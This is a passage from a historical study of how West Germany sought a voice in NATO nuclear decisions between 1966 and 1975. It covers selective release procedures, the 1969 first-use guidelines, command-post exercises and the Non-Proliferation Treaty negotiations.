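The Nuclear Planning Group worked on policy in peacetime and would have had no real part in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons in a war. Michaels explains in *No Annihilation Without Representation* that the allies would have consulted each other in the North Atlantic Council or, once France had left the integrated command, in the Defence Planning Committee, where the other fourteen members met. West Germany's permanent seat therefore gave it a say in NATO's nuclear plans, but it had to separately seek a say in whether the weapons were used.

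West Germany gained something from having a say in NATO's nuclear plans. *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (Rogers, 1969) is a memorandum that the American secretary of state sent to President Nixon ten days after Nixon took office. It reports that when the ministers returned to missile defence in the autumn of 1967, they agreed that such defences in Europe were not in NATO's interest "under present circumstances". The British wanted a statement that they never would be, but the Germans and Italians refused. The group's studies of atomic demolition munitions may also have changed German minds. Rogers reported that the Germans had "noticeably cooled" on these weapons after examining how much of Germany the explosions could destroy.

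Neither discussion was about a decision to fire nuclear weapons. A West German defence minister could help shape NATO's plans for years without knowing whether anyone would consult Bonn before the first warhead exploded in Germany.

### What Bonn asked for in 1967

This uncertainty mattered more after 1967, because NATO adopted flexible response, the strategy that the Kennedy administration had favoured. Many allies had understood the old strategy as massive nuclear retaliation against any Soviet attack, which would have left little to consult about once a war began. Under the new one, if conventional forces failed, NATO would escalate deliberately, perhaps with a demonstration shot or a few strikes on military targets, before any all-out attack on the Soviet Union. These limited strikes would fall on NATO's own territory, on the Soviet Union's allies or at sea. In central Europe, that meant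 mainly the two German states and their neighbours. Someone would have to decide during a battle whether to use a few nuclear weapons there.

In April 1967 the West German government told its allies that host countries should have a "special influence" on decisions to use nuclear weapons. It made the case Grewe had drafted a year earlier. At the planning group's first meeting that month, the other ministers conceded much less to Schröder, speaking of host countries' "direct influence" on nuclear *planning*.

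Bonn also went to Washington directly that year. According to Michaels, it made three requests, all about selective release:

- Bonn would get immediate notice whenever SACEUR asked for weapons to use from or on German soil.
- The two governments would consult before any decision to release them.
- Bonn would have to confirm any selective use of nuclear weapons by German forces acting on SACEUR's orders.

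Only the last of these was a veto, and it covered only West Germany's own soldiers. It would have fixed the weakness Grewe saw in dual key, which was that Bonn had no direct line to its own units. American units in West Germany could still have fired without German consent. For those units' weapons, Bonn was asking for early warning and a chance to state its views.

### What Bonn got in 1968

In March 1968 President Johnson approved nuclear consultation arrangements with West Germany. The State Department's historians write that these would satisfy German requests for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field". Neither they nor Michaels says how far Johnson met each of the three requests. The phrase fits the third request best, since a government normally expects to control what its own army does, but that is a guess from the wording.

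Whatever the exact terms were, they did not fully reassure Bonn. According to an American embassy cable of July 1972, more than four years after Johnson's approval, West German officials had sought further reassurance from Nixon that they would have an opportunity to influence a decision to release nuclear weapons.

Bonn's arrangement looks even weaker compared with Britain's understanding with Washington, which provided for a *joint decision* on American weapons at British bases. West Germany had asked for joint consultation, after which the President would still decide alone. In 1971 Britain similarly promised Bonn that the Prime Minister would "consult directly with" the Chancellor before releasing the British nuclear weapons stored in West Germany, even if there was no time for consultation in NATO. The Prime Minister did not need the Chancellor's agreement.

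From 1974 France deployed Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile that it would probably have fired at targets in West Germany to stop Soviet troops before they reached French soil. Bonn asked Paris for the kind of arrangement it had with Washington and London, but got no pledge until 1986. The American promise was valuable by comparison, because it gave the Chancellor a recognised claim on the US President's attention, which he did not have with the French president.

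In the spring of 1968 NATO as a whole agreed on a formula for selective use. The nuclear powers would give "special weight" to the views of the allies most directly affected, which meant:

- the country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons;
- the country or countries providing the warheads;
- the country or countries providing or manning the aircraft, missiles or guns that would deliver them.

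In a war on the central front, West Germany would nearly always have fallen into the first group, and often into the third as well. If a German artillery unit fired an American nuclear shell at a target in Lower Saxony, West Germany would count twice under the formula, the United States once, and Belgium, whose territory might be next, not at all. This was a real change from the Athens Guidelines of 1962, which gave fifteen members the same right to consultation.

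But nobody specified how much the special weight was. The formula also gave special weight to the United States as the provider of the warheads, so the country doing the weighing had a recognised stake of its own. The President could hear a strong German objection and release the weapon anyway without breaking the rule.

### Brosio's questionnaire

The allies had agreed whose views should count most, but not how those views would reach the President. During a NATO exercise in 1966, somebody asked General Lyman Lemnitzer, then SACEUR, what he did with requests for selective release. He said he put them on the desk of the secretary general, Manlio Brosio, who took them from there. In the summer of 1968, Brosio had NATO's staff send the member governments a questionnaire about what was supposed to happen once a request reached his desk.

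The questions were basic, though the alliance had kept thousands of warheads in Europe for years. Brosio's staff asked who would make the final decision, whether a government or only a commander could start the consultation, and what the Council and the Military Committee would do. They also asked whether the allies should try to reach a "convergency of judgment" on the timing, place, type and number of weapons, who would pass this judgment to the nuclear powers, and whether the nuclear powers would then tell the others what they had decided.

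Some allies, including Italy and the Netherlands, saw a chance to gain a larger voice. Rogers told Nixon that most members of the planning group were pressing for more detailed procedures. They wanted to be more certain that the small countries would have a say in decisions that affected them, and to have something to show their parliaments and publics.

On 17 December 1968 the ambassadors of the planning group's members met to discuss the answers. Every member except the United States had replied, and they largely agreed that governments should be able to give their views on any proposed use of nuclear weapons. They would do so in the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, which would receive the commanders' requests, and the secretary general would report the outcome to the nuclear powers. The allies left the final decision with the nuclear power concerned and did not aim for unanimity.

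Washington had deliberately left the question unanswered. In February 1969 Brosio visited and told the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that it was very important to have "a plausible way fixed ahead of time" for all the allies, especially the smallest, to consult in a crisis. Laird replied that detailed procedures would lead to complicated and unrealistic arrangements that could "paralyze the decisionmaker", by which he meant the United States. He said the Soviets might then doubt that NATO could act in a war, and might be tempted to test it.

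Laird's objection has some merit, but it applies much better to a proposed allied veto than to the principles of December, which required nobody's consent. A Soviet planner who knew that NATO could not fire until fourteen ambassadors had met would have had good reason to attack their communications. American officials made the same point in April 1969 about a suggestion from the British and Canadian representatives that the Council or the Defence Planning Committee should be able to veto nuclear use even after the President had released the weapons. An agreement that the allies would consult in the Council when they could, and by telephone when they could not, would have given Soviet planners little to exploit.

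The Americans also kept the rules loose for the plainer reason that this left the President free. Rogers admitted to Nixon that the allies might take continued reluctance as unwillingness to share vital decisions. Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, warned that "dragging our feet" could turn consultation into a fairly major political issue by the end of May, when the group's ministers would next meet. He recommended accepting some general principles mainly to calm the allies, and thought this might "defuse the issue for some time to come".

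Washington preferred a simple exchange of messages. Commanders would tell governments when they asked for selective release, governments would give their views to the nuclear powers, and the nuclear powers would announce their decisions. In July Nixon approved a change to the American position on release requests, as the White House's *Your Memorandum on NATO Consultation for Release of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) records. He also let Laird make other changes that did not affect the substance, to try to win over the rest of the planning group. The White House told Laird to avoid "any peremptory rejection of further discussion".

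The American view had hardly changed five years later. In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US ambassador to NATO, told his colleagues that trying to form a collective view on using nuclear weapons could "impede the process", and that this was not the aim of consultation. Germans sometimes describe the outcome more generously. The German Council on Foreign Relations' *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy* (2025) lists "rules for consultation within the Alliance" among the things NATO agreed on in the Cold War. Those rules set out where to send messages and in what order, but they did not oblige the President to wait for an answer.

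### Writing the guidelines of 1969

Bonn had more success shaping the principles for using the weapons. On 11 October 1968 the planning group met in Bonn and invited West Germany and Britain to draft political guidelines for NATO's commanders on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The two governments started in November and aimed to have drafts ready by March, so that ministers could discuss them in London at the end of May.

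They were drafting after two years of discouraging studies. Rogers reported that none of the group's work so far had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its tactical weapons without destroying most of Europe. The ministers had concluded that using these weapons first was "not necessarily in NATO's interest". But none of the allies wanted to renounce first use, because they believed the threat of it helped deter the Soviets.

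The Americans and the Europeans also disagreed about what tactical weapons were for. Most Europeans wanted NATO to threaten nuclear use early, so that an attacker would risk a strike by long-range American forces. The Americans worried more about how to limit a war if deterrence failed, and preferred to fight longer with conventional weapons. Rogers thought geography made it impossible to resolve this disagreement completely, because a tactical nuclear war would destroy mainly Europe, while a strategic one would destroy mainly targets in the United States and the Soviet Union.

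By January 1969, the Germans and the British disagreed on only two questions, both about the draft's contents. One was whether it should deal with predelegation, giving commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. The other was whether it should limit the weapons' explosive power, and so the fallout, according to the area where NATO would use them. Rogers does not record who took which side, but Bonn probably pressed for the limits on explosive power, since Grewe had included them in his list of German wishes in 1966.

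The Americans asked the British and West German governments to keep in touch as they worked. Rogers expected a moderate text, since Britain had nuclear weapons and was not on the Continent, while West Germany had none and would be on the front line. He expected any American objections to be mostly about degree and emphasis. He wanted the drafts to be realistic about the risks of nuclear use without undermining European confidence in the American commitment.

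NATO adopted the result in 1969 as the *Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons by NATO*. The guidelines treated first use mainly as a signal of the alliance's resolve, meant to persuade the enemy to stop. This suited West Germany fairly well. A signal needs few weapons, while trying to win the battle with tactical weapons might have needed hundreds, many of them exploding in Germany. Using them as a signal also preserved the threat of further escalation, which Bonn relied on to deter an attack.

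The guidelines were probably the most valuable thing West Germany got from the planning group in these years. A country with no nuclear weapons had helped to write the alliance's policy on when to use American ones, and commanders would have had that policy in mind when drawing up their requests. However, the guidelines were provisional and covered only the first use. The Americans had urged the allies to think about what would follow if the Soviets fired back. Rogers wrote that many allies were reluctant to do so because it posed an "unsolvable dilemma", since first use risked the destruction of Europe, but too much hesitation about it would weaken the deterrent.

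### A request for release, step by step

Suppose that in about 1975 Soviet and East German troops are breaking through a West German corps, and its commander believes conventional weapons will not stop them. A request for selective release would go through roughly these steps. The lower steps come from *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy Decisions* (1968), a paper by Carne, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and the upper ones from Michaels.

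1. **The corps asks its army group for nuclear support.** The army group is the lowest headquarters that can make a formal request. The corps commander is German, but he is acting as SACEUR's subordinate and does not speak for Bonn.
2. **The request climbs to SACEUR.** Each headquarters on the way judges whether the situation is desperate enough and whether it agrees with the plan. The West German government has no formal part in this.
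3. **SACEUR alerts the governments.** He sends a warning, known as a Whiskey message, and then the request itself, a Romeo message. They go to the Defence Planning Committee and the capitals, and Bonn now officially knows.
4. **Bonn gives its view.** Its ambassador speaks in the Defence Planning Committee, where the allies should give German views special weight. The Chancellor can also take the matter up directly with the President under the arrangement of 1968.
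5. **The secretary general passes on the allies' views.** They go to Washington, and to London if the warheads are British.
6. **The President decides.** He tells SACEUR, the allied governments and the Council.
7. **SACEUR orders the units to fire.** If they are German, Bonn may have a last chance to stop them, provided that Johnson granted its request of 1967 to confirm such orders and that its message gets through. If they are American, it has none.

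Bonn's main chance to influence the outcome therefore came at the fourth step, and the Americans had several ways to bypass it. SACEUR also commanded the American forces in Europe, so he could talk to Washington without going through NATO. In 1969 American officials discussed letting him make informal requests, or consult Washington before making a request, without telling some or all of the other allies. A promise to notify Bonn of SACEUR's requests might not have covered a conversation he had before making one.

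The same officials saw no obligation to consult NATO even about a formal request "unless and until the US tentatively decided to grant" it, so the President could turn SACEUR down without asking the Germans. This mattered to Bonn because one of its two old fears was that the Americans would not use nuclear weapons to defend West Germany. The rules gave Bonn some chance to argue against a strike on German soil, but much less chance to argue for one.

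West Germany could also go unconsulted if time was short. In 1983 British officials still said that the allies' views would reach the nuclear powers "if time permitted". The 1985 Senate report that found consultation was not mandatory also said that the chain of command did not require it before the release of nuclear weapons.

Carne had watched NATO's FALLEX exercise in 1968 and thought the procedure was fundamentally wrong. It seemed to be adapted from the way armies request artillery or air support, which works well when a brigade wants more guns because the officers who decide are nearby and know the situation. Carne thought this method was hopeless for deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Commanders at each level concentrated on whether the local unit was really in trouble, and national leaders finally received a case for only one nuclear option. Staff officers in the exercise were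 also seen taking care to write requests that made the situation look desperate enough for leaders to say yes.

Carne wanted lower commanders to report what was happening and higher ones to send an objective comparison of the alternatives. This would have helped Bonn in particular. Under the existing procedure, the Chancellor would have had to respond quickly to a plan that several headquarters had already endorsed. With a range of options, he could have argued for fewer weapons, a different target or another day of conventional fighting.

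### What WINTEX-75 showed

NATO rehearsed the upper half of this procedure in the 1975 exercise WINTEX-75. SACEUR and his Atlantic counterpart sent the Defence Planning Committee a few warnings and release requests. The Military Committee gave its views, the Defence Planning Committee discussed the matter, and the secretary general passed the result to the nuclear powers. Governments also took part from their capitals. In London, a mock cabinet read the commanders' messages and sent instructions to the British ambassador.

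The consultation route was usable but slow. American officials worried about how long warnings and requests took to get from the commanders to the committee and the capitals, a problem that earlier exercises had also shown. The warnings were meant to let governments start thinking before a request arrived, but the fighting would continue in the meantime, so every hour a message spent in transit left the allies less time to discuss it. Because the allies had promised to consult only if there was time, slow communications weakened West Germany's voice without anyone deciding to ignore it.

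The exercise was also a poor test of how much the Americans would listen. The West German ambassador to NATO complained that his country had taken part at a high level and others had not, so he doubted that the exercise was useful. His complaint seems fair, because an exercise with junior officials in the leading roles can test whether a German objection reaches the Americans but can hardly show whether it would change a President's mind.

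Later exercises had much the same fault. After WINTEX-77, American assessors noted that players tended to skip the complicated process of getting fifteen countries to go to war together. ABLE ARCHER 83 practised the move from conventional to nuclear operations, but NATO's political authorities did not take part.

NATO also had to decide what to tell the Soviets. If first use was a signal, they had to understand it, and by 1974 the planning group was studying how NATO should communicate its intentions. A warning before the allies had decided to strike would amount to an ultimatum. Once they had decided, NATO could explain that the strike was limited, but the warning might give the Soviets time to attack first. An analysis of an exercise in 1983 found that NATO still had no formal procedure for this.

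### Why Bonn did not simply want a veto

Although the Americans had many ways to bypass West Germany, its government did not ask for a veto over every nuclear weapon on its soil. Some Germans wanted one, but the government held back because, as earlier German statements had made clear, a veto would make deterrence less believable, and a slow decision could be worse for Germany than a quick one.

Rogers's list of the dilemmas the planning group had uncovered shows why this was so hard for Bonn. Using nuclear weapons early would limit the loss of territory and might avoid a larger strike later, but such a grave decision needed time. Using them on NATO's own territory might be less likely to provoke escalation, but would do more damage at home. In West Germany, NATO might bomb largely the same territory it was trying not to lose.

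A veto would also have been difficult to limit to one country. If West Germany could block weapons because they were on its soil, Italy or Turkey could reasonably have claimed the same right. The British and Canadian suggestion of 1968 went further and would have given a whole committee a veto. Depending on how that committee voted, governments farther from the fighting might have held up a strike that Bonn thought necessary. Bonn was safer with special influence over one decision-maker than with one vote among fourteen.

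A veto would also have carried a domestic risk. In the mid-1950s some members of the Danish government had worried that a part in nuclear decisions would bring heavy responsibility, because Danes who knew that their government could influence the decision would press it not to allow the weapons' use. A West German chancellor with a known veto would have faced the same pressure, probably much stronger, and Soviet leaders could have tried to increase it with threats.

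Even ordinary consultation could help the Soviet Union. In early 1983 the KGB told some of its station chiefs to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and described the alliance's consultation procedure to them quite accurately. Longer consultations would have given Soviet agents more time to notice them.

Bonn's reaction to a 1973 agreement shows that it took the danger of delay seriously. That June, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, promising to "immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other" if there was a risk of nuclear conflict. Georg Leber, the West German defence minister, told the Americans that many German officials read this as obliging the nuclear powers to consult before using nuclear weapons. If so, he said, it seemed to undermine flexible response. Some allies also thought the agreement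 put Washington's consultations with Moscow above those with NATO.

American officials replied that the agreement did not ban the use of nuclear weapons and would no longer bind the United States in a war, and that American promises to the allies still stood. They had discussed the draft with the British before signing it, but had not consulted all of their other allies.

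## 1966–1975: whether consultation explains West Germany's restraint

Three things could count as West German restraint in these years. Bonn stopped asking for a share in a jointly owned nuclear force, it did not build a bomb, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, signing in November 1969 and ratifying in May 1975. Consultation may have contributed to all, some or none of these, and the dates are the best evidence for which. This section explains the treaty first because its wording determined what NATO could still offer West Germany.

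### What the treaty left open

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". All other members promise in Article II not to receive such weapons or control over them, and not to make their own. A "recipient" can be a group of states, so the United States could not have handed warheads to a jointly owned fleet like the Multilateral Force. Neither article mentions consultation, planning or alliances.

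The Americans deliberately left NATO's nuclear arrangements out of the treaty. In April 1967 they gave their allies a list of interpretations, a copy of which accompanies *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin 1967), a State Department paper for President Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral. According to the list, the treaty deals only with what it prohibits, "not with what is permitted". It therefore did not cover allied consultation and planning, so long as no transfer of weapons or control resulted. Nor did it cover American warheads in West Germany, or German ownership of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. In a war, a German unit would receive an American warhead under dual key, but the Americans held that the treaty "would no longer be controlling" once a decision had been made to go to war.

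Moscow had objected to much of this at first. When McNamara proposed his committee in 1965, Soviet diplomats protested that it would give West Germany "a hand in working out the strategy of their use", as Alberque recounts. The American draft treaty of August 1965 banned only transfers into a country's *national* control, which left room for the Multilateral Force. The Soviet draft of September would have denied non-nuclear states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, feared that this wording would outlaw arrangements NATO already had. But he also saw a possible bargain, in which the Soviets would drop the wording if the Americans gave up the Multilateral Force.

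The bargain took another year. In December 1965 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was still describing "some sort of committee" as camouflage for German access to the weapons, and in January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote much the same to Johnson. Johnson replied that proliferation meant a country without nuclear weapons getting its own, or becoming able to fire someone else's without "the explicit concurrent decision" of a nuclear power. By this definition, a committee that only discussed plans clearly did not count as proliferation. Neither did a joint force with an American veto, which Moscow liked less. By June 1966 the Soviet ambassador in Washington was telling the Americans that neither NATO's existing arrangements nor fuller consultation worried him. Soviet negotiators now asked mostly about control, especially whether an ally could take possession of an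 American weapon and fire it against American wishes.

The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, met Gromyko in New York on 22 September 1966, the day Hughes finished his intelligence report on the Special Committee. Gromyko said that if the Multilateral Force and the British alternative had really been abandoned, the Soviet Union would be "fully satisfied". The next day, at the United Nations, the Soviet delegation accused the Americans of leaving loopholes for West Germany, and Rusk complained bluntly. On 24 September Gromyko made the concession that mattered most for the planning group. He agreed that the treaty should list only what it banned and should cover warheads but not the means of delivering them. He also said he was not suggesting a ban on consultation, though he kept the right to raise it again separately.

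Officials from the two sides then went through the text word by word for about a week. The Soviets dropped their proposed bans on "participation" and "access", along with wording that would have stopped NATO from training allied crews or keeping warheads on allied territory. The Americans agreed that nobody could transfer weapons through a group of states. In mid-October, Rusk brought the draft to Johnson and assured him that it would not affect any NATO planning committee. Johnson reportedly thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would agree, but he approved the draft, and the Soviets had agreed by December.

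The Soviets never endorsed the American interpretations. Washington did not ask them to, and hoped only that they would not contradict them. On 28 April 1967 the head of the American disarmament agency, William Foster, handed the list to his Soviet counterpart, who took it without comment, and Soviet delegates did not mention NATO again in the negotiations. This worried some West Germans. Bonn's commissioner for disarmament, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, described the ambiguity as "a quite conscious dissent" between the two superpowers, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an introduction to West German documents. The silence lasted for more than forty years, but he was right that it did not mean agreement. At a conference on the treaty in April 2015, Russia complained that NATO's nuclear sharing violated it, and the complaint also covered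 the allies' part in nuclear planning.

The United States could offer West Germany either consultation or a share in a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, and the Soviet Union found consultation more tolerable. It put up with a West German seat on the Nuclear Planning Group in order to be rid of the fleet proposal.

Bonn found out about the bargain late. *Consultations with the FRG* (Moser 1967), a memorandum for the American disarmament agency, reviews what the Americans had told the West Germans and when. Until the autumn of 1966, the Americans had "stood foursquare" with Bonn on keeping the Multilateral Force compatible with a treaty. On 18 October, Rusk decided to show the Soviets new treaty wording that excluded the force before raising it with the West Germans or the other allies. He saw no use in stirring up the allies until he was sure the Soviets were serious. That same autumn, NATO was preparing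 a permanent committee to consult West Germany on nuclear policy.

### Four explanations

Hughes's report of September 1966 contains the best contemporary case that consultation satisfied Bonn. He judged that a permanent successor to the Special Committee "may well suffice" to meet Germany's remaining wish for security and status, provided it kept up the momentum of the previous sixteen months. He added that Bonn had softened its resistance to a non-proliferation treaty and would apparently be willing to join one if NATO met its minimum wishes, though he thought these might still include "some semblance" of hardware.

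A harsher explanation is that the United States forced West Germany to hold back. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that promising to protect an ally may not be enough to keep it from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally in a dangerous place can never be sure the promise will last, so it will want its own weapons as insurance. By Gerzhoy's count, reported in *Article Review 50* (Miller, 2016), twelve of the United States' twenty-seven Cold War clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite American protection. In Gerzhoy's account, the protector must therefore threaten to abandon the ally if it goes ahead and assure it of continued protection if it stops. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did. Gerzhoy lists consultation, along with troop deployments, among the assurances that accompany the threat.

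Other scholars doubt that West Germany needed much forcing to go without nuclear weapons. Bollfrass, in *Strategic Gossip*, thinks that political scientists have exaggerated its interest in a bomb. On this view, Bonn wanted influence and equal rank, and it had no weapons programme to stop.

The remaining explanation is political change. Tension in Europe fell after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, more West Germans wanted better relations with the East, and the government that took office in the autumn of 1969 wanted them more than its predecessor had.

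These explanations overlap. For example, a government might have no plans for a bomb partly because it feared losing American protection. But the explanations imply different turning points.

| Explanation | Demand for hardware | Not building a bomb | Joining the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation satisfied Bonn | Fades as the committee proves useful | Becomes firmer after 1966 | Objections fade once Bonn has its permanent seat |
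| American pressure | Ends when Washington refuses or threatens | A weapons effort stops after a threat | Signature follows pressure |
| Bonn never meant to build | Lasts as long as it helps Bonn's rank or bargaining | No weapons effort at any date | Objections concern something other than plans for a bomb |
| Détente and a new government | Fades as tension falls | Little change | Signature follows a change of policy or government |

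### The demand for hardware

Hughes dated the decline in West German pressure for nuclear hardware from the spring of 1965, which is early for consultation to have caused it. McNamara proposed his committee only on 31 May 1965, and its planning group did not discuss strategy until February 1966. The timing fits the failure of the Multilateral Force better, since Johnson had told his officials in December 1964 to stop pressing the allies to accept it.

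The committee had more effect later. Hughes listed it among several causes because it gave the Germans somewhere to voice their worries about nuclear policy. He also listed the end of the talks on a joint force, NATO's preoccupation with the French withdrawal, less fear of war, and the knowledge in Bonn that most allies would not welcome the demand and that France would oppose it vehemently. He expected the German leaders who had publicly committed themselves to hardware to keep asking for it, "even if only for the record".

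West German statements from 1966 support this mixed account. Moser records that Foster went to Bonn in July and told Foreign Minister Schröder and Defence Minister von Hassel that he personally saw no sense in holding out for hardware that was becoming "ever more unobtainable". Von Hassel hinted that his government might give it up. But that same week Chancellor Erhard wrote to Johnson that a treaty must leave the option of a joint force open.

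Erhard had changed his position by 26 September, when he told Johnson in Washington that people had stopped expecting hardware, provided the German public could see "which voice they would have in nuclear strategy". The remark, which Alberque quotes from the American record, is the most direct evidence that Bonn accepted consultation in place of a share in nuclear weapons. The two leaders' joint statement recommended a permanent nuclear planning committee.

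Erhard was in a weak bargaining position, however. His government had fallen behind on the American arms it had promised to buy to offset the cost of the American garrison, and it would lose power within weeks. Foster had advised Johnson to use the visit to drop the Multilateral Force, and four days before Erhard spoke, Rusk had begun talking to Gromyko about abandoning it. If Erhard had insisted on hardware, he would have been asking for something the Americans were about to trade away.

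The evidence therefore suggests that consultation played a modest part in West Germany's restraint. A permanent seat gave Erhard something to show for giving up a policy that had already failed, and he said himself that Germans would want to know what voice they were getting. But consultation did not start the decline in West Germany's demand or take the joint force out of consideration.

Not everyone in his party took the loss calmly. Malin reported in April 1967 that many important Christian Democrats had seen the Multilateral Force as a way to regain the international standing they thought Germany deserved. They resented the treaty for ruling out that force and every similar option short of a full European federation. (The Americans held that a federated Europe could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France, if it had a single government for defence and foreign policy.)

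### The bomb West Germany did not build

In 1954, twelve years before NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons, so its restraint cannot have begun with consultation.

According to a 1966 intelligence estimate cited by the National Security Archive, an American research group, West Germany could have produced enough material for a nuclear weapon within two years. In March 1969 senior French officials told the British that West Germany had secret plutonium projects, and an adviser to de Gaulle was sure that the Germans wanted a national nuclear force. British intelligence spent months reviewing the evidence. In a draft report quoted by Bollfrass, it found "no evidence" of a military programme, thought that one would be technically difficult, and considered any German wish for one "extremely unlikely".

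Some British officials suspected that the French were spreading the story for their own ends, since Britain and West Germany were planning to develop uranium-enrichment centrifuges together. In *German Nuclear Work* (1969), a file of British correspondence, H. T. Morgan called the French claims baseless and dismissed them as "flesh creeping". The British wanted the centrifuge project, which gave them a motive to believe this. But the technical review covered every indicator that British intelligence could find, and its findings match those of American officials in the early 1960s.

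The best evidence on the other side comes from the 1950s. The secret French offer of 1957 grew into a joint project of France, Italy and West Germany, which shows that Adenauer's government was willing to take part in making nuclear weapons outside Germany. The project ended because de Gaulle stopped it after he returned to power in June 1958, not because of American pressure or West German restraint.

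One of the main disagreements in the literature is how much weight to give this project. Some studies that compare countries' nuclear histories classify West Germany as a country that pursued the bomb, and others as one that did not. Bollfrass and Darren Lim give three reasons why so many find a nuclear ambition. They argue that researchers report only the evidence that confirms it, treat a project shared with allies as a plan for an independent force, and combine what Germans may have wanted in the 1950s with the nuclear industry that existed a decade later. Their criticism weakens the claim that West Germany was trying to build its own bomb in the 1960s and that somebody had to stop it. Some doubt about German intentions remains, because a government that joins a shared weapons project plainly has some interest in the weapons.

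Gerzhoy also needs evidence that Bonn heard a threat and changed course because of it. Kennedy's 1962 warning about withdrawing American forces was direct, but he gave it to a British minister. In the mid-1960s American officials did link the size of their garrison to West German behaviour, but they wanted money. Even then they had limited success. Bonn paid only $267 million in the first year of an agreement worth more than a billion dollars. The Americans also could not easily carry out the threat, because a large withdrawal might have frightened West Germany into wanting nuclear weapons.

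Miller finds Gerzhoy's history convincing and agrees that American coercion and assurances together turned Bonn away from the bomb. But he objects that Gerzhoy does not specify what it takes to reassure an ally, including how many troops and "exactly what type of consultation". He also asks why an ally would begin pursuing nuclear weapons if it could foresee American pressure to stop. Miller suggests that Bonn may not have expected that pressure, because Washington had no firm reputation for punishing would-be nuclear states until the 1970s.

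Miller also points to Gerzhoy's claim that Johnson's decision to abandon the Multilateral Force undermined American assurances and led Bonn to flirt with nuclear weapons again. If so, the promise of a share in the weapons had helped reassure Bonn, and the planning group had to replace that reassurance. Hughes, writing at the time, thought instead that German concern about security was shrinking, and he considered a national bomb very unlikely whether or not the committee succeeded. But he was describing what German leaders did and said, and he could have missed what they discussed among themselves. Jonas Schneider, who has shown how much material on the question the German archives hold, published a reply to Gerzhoy in *Correspondence* (Schneider and Gerzhoy 2016), so historians have not settled the matter.

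American power may have restrained West Germany without any threat being made. Hughes expected that if West Germany broke its 1954 promise, its European allies, the United States and the Soviet Union would react strongly. He also expected its place in Western defence to change radically and the country to be less secure in the long run. German leaders could work this out for themselves. Such pressure is weaker than the coercion Gerzhoy describes, but it preserves his central point that West Germany's dependence on American forces gave it a strong reason to hold back.

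The best-supported explanation is that West Germany never decided to build its own bomb because American protection, and the risk of losing it, made doing so unattractive. Some leaders kept the possibility in mind. Consultation may have helped keep it only a possibility by making dependence on the United States easier to accept, but there is no record of a West German government weighing a bomb against its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group.

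### Three years of argument over the treaty

In February 1969 Schröder, by then defence minister, told his American counterpart that there was "no issue whatsoever" of West Germany making nuclear weapons or having national authority over them. His government was then refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have bound it to do neither. Its reasons for refusing are the hardest test of the idea that consultation satisfied West Germany.

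NATO agreed to create the Nuclear Planning Group on 14 December 1966. West Germany's objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty then grew, though they should have eased if a permanent seat was what it had been waiting for. Kurt Georg Kiesinger had just replaced Erhard as chancellor, leading a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. His finance minister, Franz Josef Strauß, had ordered West Germany's first nuclear launchers. In mid-February 1967 Strauß wrote to Kiesinger that he would "fight against" the treaty and that it was unthinkable for the government to join it while he was a minister.

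Malin wrote his paper on 21 April 1967, two weeks after the planning group's first meeting. He believed that all of Bonn's problems with the treaty came from one unspoken concern, "a reluctance to relinquish for all time Germany's access to atomic military power". The Germans did not want to give this up, he thought, without some prospect that the Soviets would relax their opposition to reunification. Malin also reported a vocal press campaign and an "influential nucleus of hard core opponents" in the Chancellor's own party, government and parliament. Kiesinger was said to want a time limit of perhaps fifteen years. (The final treaty had a term of twenty-five, after which its members would decide whether to extend it.)

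This was an American's reading of a motive that, by his own account, the Germans did not state, so it calls for some caution. It does not show that anyone in Bonn planned to build a weapon. A politician who never expected to use the nuclear option could still refuse to give it up without getting something in return, particularly when the Soviets, who controlled the other half of Germany, badly wanted West Germany to give it up. But the paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that a seat on the Nuclear Planning Group had satisfied Bonn. The seat gave West Germany more influence over American weapons, but it did nothing for reunification, and a promise to forgo nuclear weapons would still be permanent.

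Malin noted that the Germans also resented Washington for seeking agreement with the Soviets on a draft of the treaty before consulting its allies on the text. After December the Americans tried to make up for this by consulting Bonn "patiently and exhaustively", in Malin's words, and most of the changes they then proposed to the Soviets came directly from German requests. Some concerned safeguards, because Bonn did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency to take over inspections that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already carried out. Consultation on the treaty's wording therefore gave West Germany some real concessions, even though consultation on nuclear strategy did not make it want the treaty.

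The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and West Germany did not sign. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and leader of the Social Democrats, urged Kiesinger that month to sign by early autumn, arguing that the "credibility of our détente policy" depended on it. Strauß, who led the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, was prepared to break up the two parties' joint group in parliament if the government signed. Even the people who favoured signing did not much like the treaty. An American diplomat had written in November 1967 that among the fifty or sixty top politicians and officials in Bonn "there is not one who supports the NPT".

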